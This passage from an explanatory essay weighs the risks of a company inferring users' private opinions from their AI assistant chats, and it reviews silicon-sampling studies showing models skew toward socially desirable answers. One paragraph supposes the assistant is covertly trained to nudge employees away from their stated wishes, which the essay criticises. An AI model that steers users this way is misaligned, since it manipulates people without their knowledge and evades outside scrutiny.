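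The noise hides whether Maya is in the data, but others can still make guesses about her from the results for people like her. If the company reported that 95% of employees at her firm privately wanted to stay, her manager would reasonably guess that she did too, even if she had never used an assistant.

Publication could still help her a lot. Like the Saudi men, her colleagues may each be going along with a view that few of them hold. But publication would help the landlord in the same way. If the company reported that most landlords in a city privately wanted to avoid tenants of a certain ethnic group, landlords who had thought they were alone might stop pretending to be fair. The false impression that everyone supports equal treatment protects tenants. The company would therefore have to choose which hidden majorities to reveal, and by choosing, it would take sides in public disputes.

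The company could avoid a public shock by using the count in training without publishing it. Its assistant would learn to expect that employees who say they welcome relocation would rather stay. But Maya's colleagues still wouldn't know one another's views, so the pressure on them wouldn't change. People who really wanted to move would receive hints about withdrawing. Some would ask what the hints meant, and the company could include those questions in its next count as further evidence of reluctance. Nobody outside the company could check or dispute the figure. This seems the worst of the three options, because it influences people without giving them the information that could help them.

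If the company does neither, a false consensus may last longer than it needs to. That is a real loss, but others can correct it too. Maya's firm could hold an anonymous vote on the relocation plan, or a trade union could run a survey. The company could also invite users to answer a question, after telling them who would see the total. Fewer people would take part than in a count of everyone's chats, and they might be unrepresentative. But people could decline, and those who took part would be answering the question themselves instead of having an answer inferred from something else.

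Doing neither protects people only if the company never makes the count. Once it has sorted users by what they privately want, someone else can demand or steal the result.

### If a government gets the data

A government that obtained the underlying records would learn who dissents. In the ten-person example, dissent rose to 90% because one person's threshold had fallen to 10. If the government detained her before she spoke, one of the remaining nine people, or 11%, would be dissenting, and nobody else would join because the next threshold would be 20. With the records, the government might need to arrest only one person instead of having to frighten everybody.

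Chats wouldn't show people's thresholds directly, but someone who asks whether a demonstration is legal and what to bring is probably closer to joining than someone who only complains. If the company broke down even a published, anonymous total by region, the government could use it to decide which regions to police more heavily. A government might also respond by dropping the unpopular policy, but people whose safety depends on that response have good reason not to count on it.

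### If people know that their chats count

Chats become less private once people know that a company counts the opinions in them. Participants in the music experiment changed how they used the like button after learning what the algorithm tracked, even though they had nothing to fear. A citizen of a one-party state has much more reason to change what she says. Her chat makes almost no difference to a total of millions, but she alone would suffer the consequences if someone traced it to her, so even a small fear of being traced could outweigh her wish to be counted.

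Suppose 70 of every 100 users privately oppose a policy, and their chats show it. After the company announces its count, 30 of those 70 start writing as if they supported the policy. The next count is 40 opponents and 60 supporters. If the company publishes this as private opinion, it will tell the 40 who still write openly that they are a minority even among people speaking freely. That would discourage them more than an ordinary poll would, because they know that people lie to pollsters.

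People could also push the count the other way. An organisation that wanted to seem popular could open thousands of accounts and have them confide support for it. And if a government fell, some of its sincere supporters would have reason to pretend they had always opposed it, as Kuran observed of people after revolutions.

### If the company is wrong

A mistaken announcement could also produce evidence that seems to confirm it, as the weighted-average formula shows. Suppose employees at a firm would mostly like to move, so that their private wish to stay is only 30 on a scale from 0 to 100. They think their colleagues expect 20, and with an audience weight of 3 they say

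(30 + 3 × 20) / 4 = 22.5

The company then wrongly reports that employees privately put their wish to stay at 80. If they believe it and take 80 as what their colleagues now expect, they say

(30 + 3 × 80) / 4 = 67.5

Nobody's private preference has changed, but people suddenly say they want to stay. The report has created a new falsification, though an observer would conclude that it had freed them to speak honestly.

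The formula exaggerates how easily people would believe such a report. The Saudi men had good reason to trust their figure, because it described a survey they had just taken with people they could see. Still, their beliefs about their neighbours remained different months later, which suggests that a false figure could also have a lasting effect if people accepted it. A company could also steer opinion without inventing a number, by publishing only the hidden majorities it liked.

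A company that publishes a count should at least include its method, its estimated error rates and a comparison with an anonymous survey. If outsiders can't check the count, people have only the company's word as a reason to revise what they believe about their neighbours.

### Why a simulated public is no substitute

A company could avoid using anyone's chats by asking a language model to simulate the public. Researchers call this silicon sampling. They describe a series of invented people to the model, each with an age, a political party and other traits, and ask how each would answer a survey.

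In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) created 5,441 simulated people, matching the number of respondents they used from a 2020 American election survey. They put ten of the survey's questions to three models from the Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 families. On sensitive subjects, the models leaned more towards socially desirable answers than the real respondents did. Rewording the questions more neutrally, to ask what "this respondent" would think, brought two of the three models closer to the human answers. Most of these improvements were too uneven to suggest they would carry over to other questions.

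On every question where the researchers identified a socially desirable answer, it was also the more left-leaning one, so a political bias in the models could look the same as a bias toward desirable answers. Either bias would make the models unreliable guides to unpopular opinions. The researchers suspect that developers cause much of the problem by training models not to express prejudice. That training makes sense for an assistant, but it hides views that a survey is supposed to find.

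Newer models also simulate people who are too alike. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, 2026) used the choices that 1,991 adults in Chile, 843 in France and 434 in Brazil had made between pairs of policy proposals. The researchers described each person to open-weight models, which anyone can download, and had the models choose in that person's place. They then placed the real and simulated people on a map according to their choices. In the main comparisons, the simulated people varied only 0.4% to 10.5% as much as the real ones. A simulated public like this would contain few of the unusual opinions that people are most likely to hide.

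Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed 12% to 31% of the simulated choices. In one test on the Chilean data, the models picked the same proposal as the real person 53% to 61% of the time, while a simple rule based on each proposal's general popularity did so 68% of the time.

Even a simulation that matched a survey perfectly wouldn't reveal private opinion. The American respondents were answering researchers, and some may not have said quite what they thought, so a model that reproduced their answers would include the same distortions.
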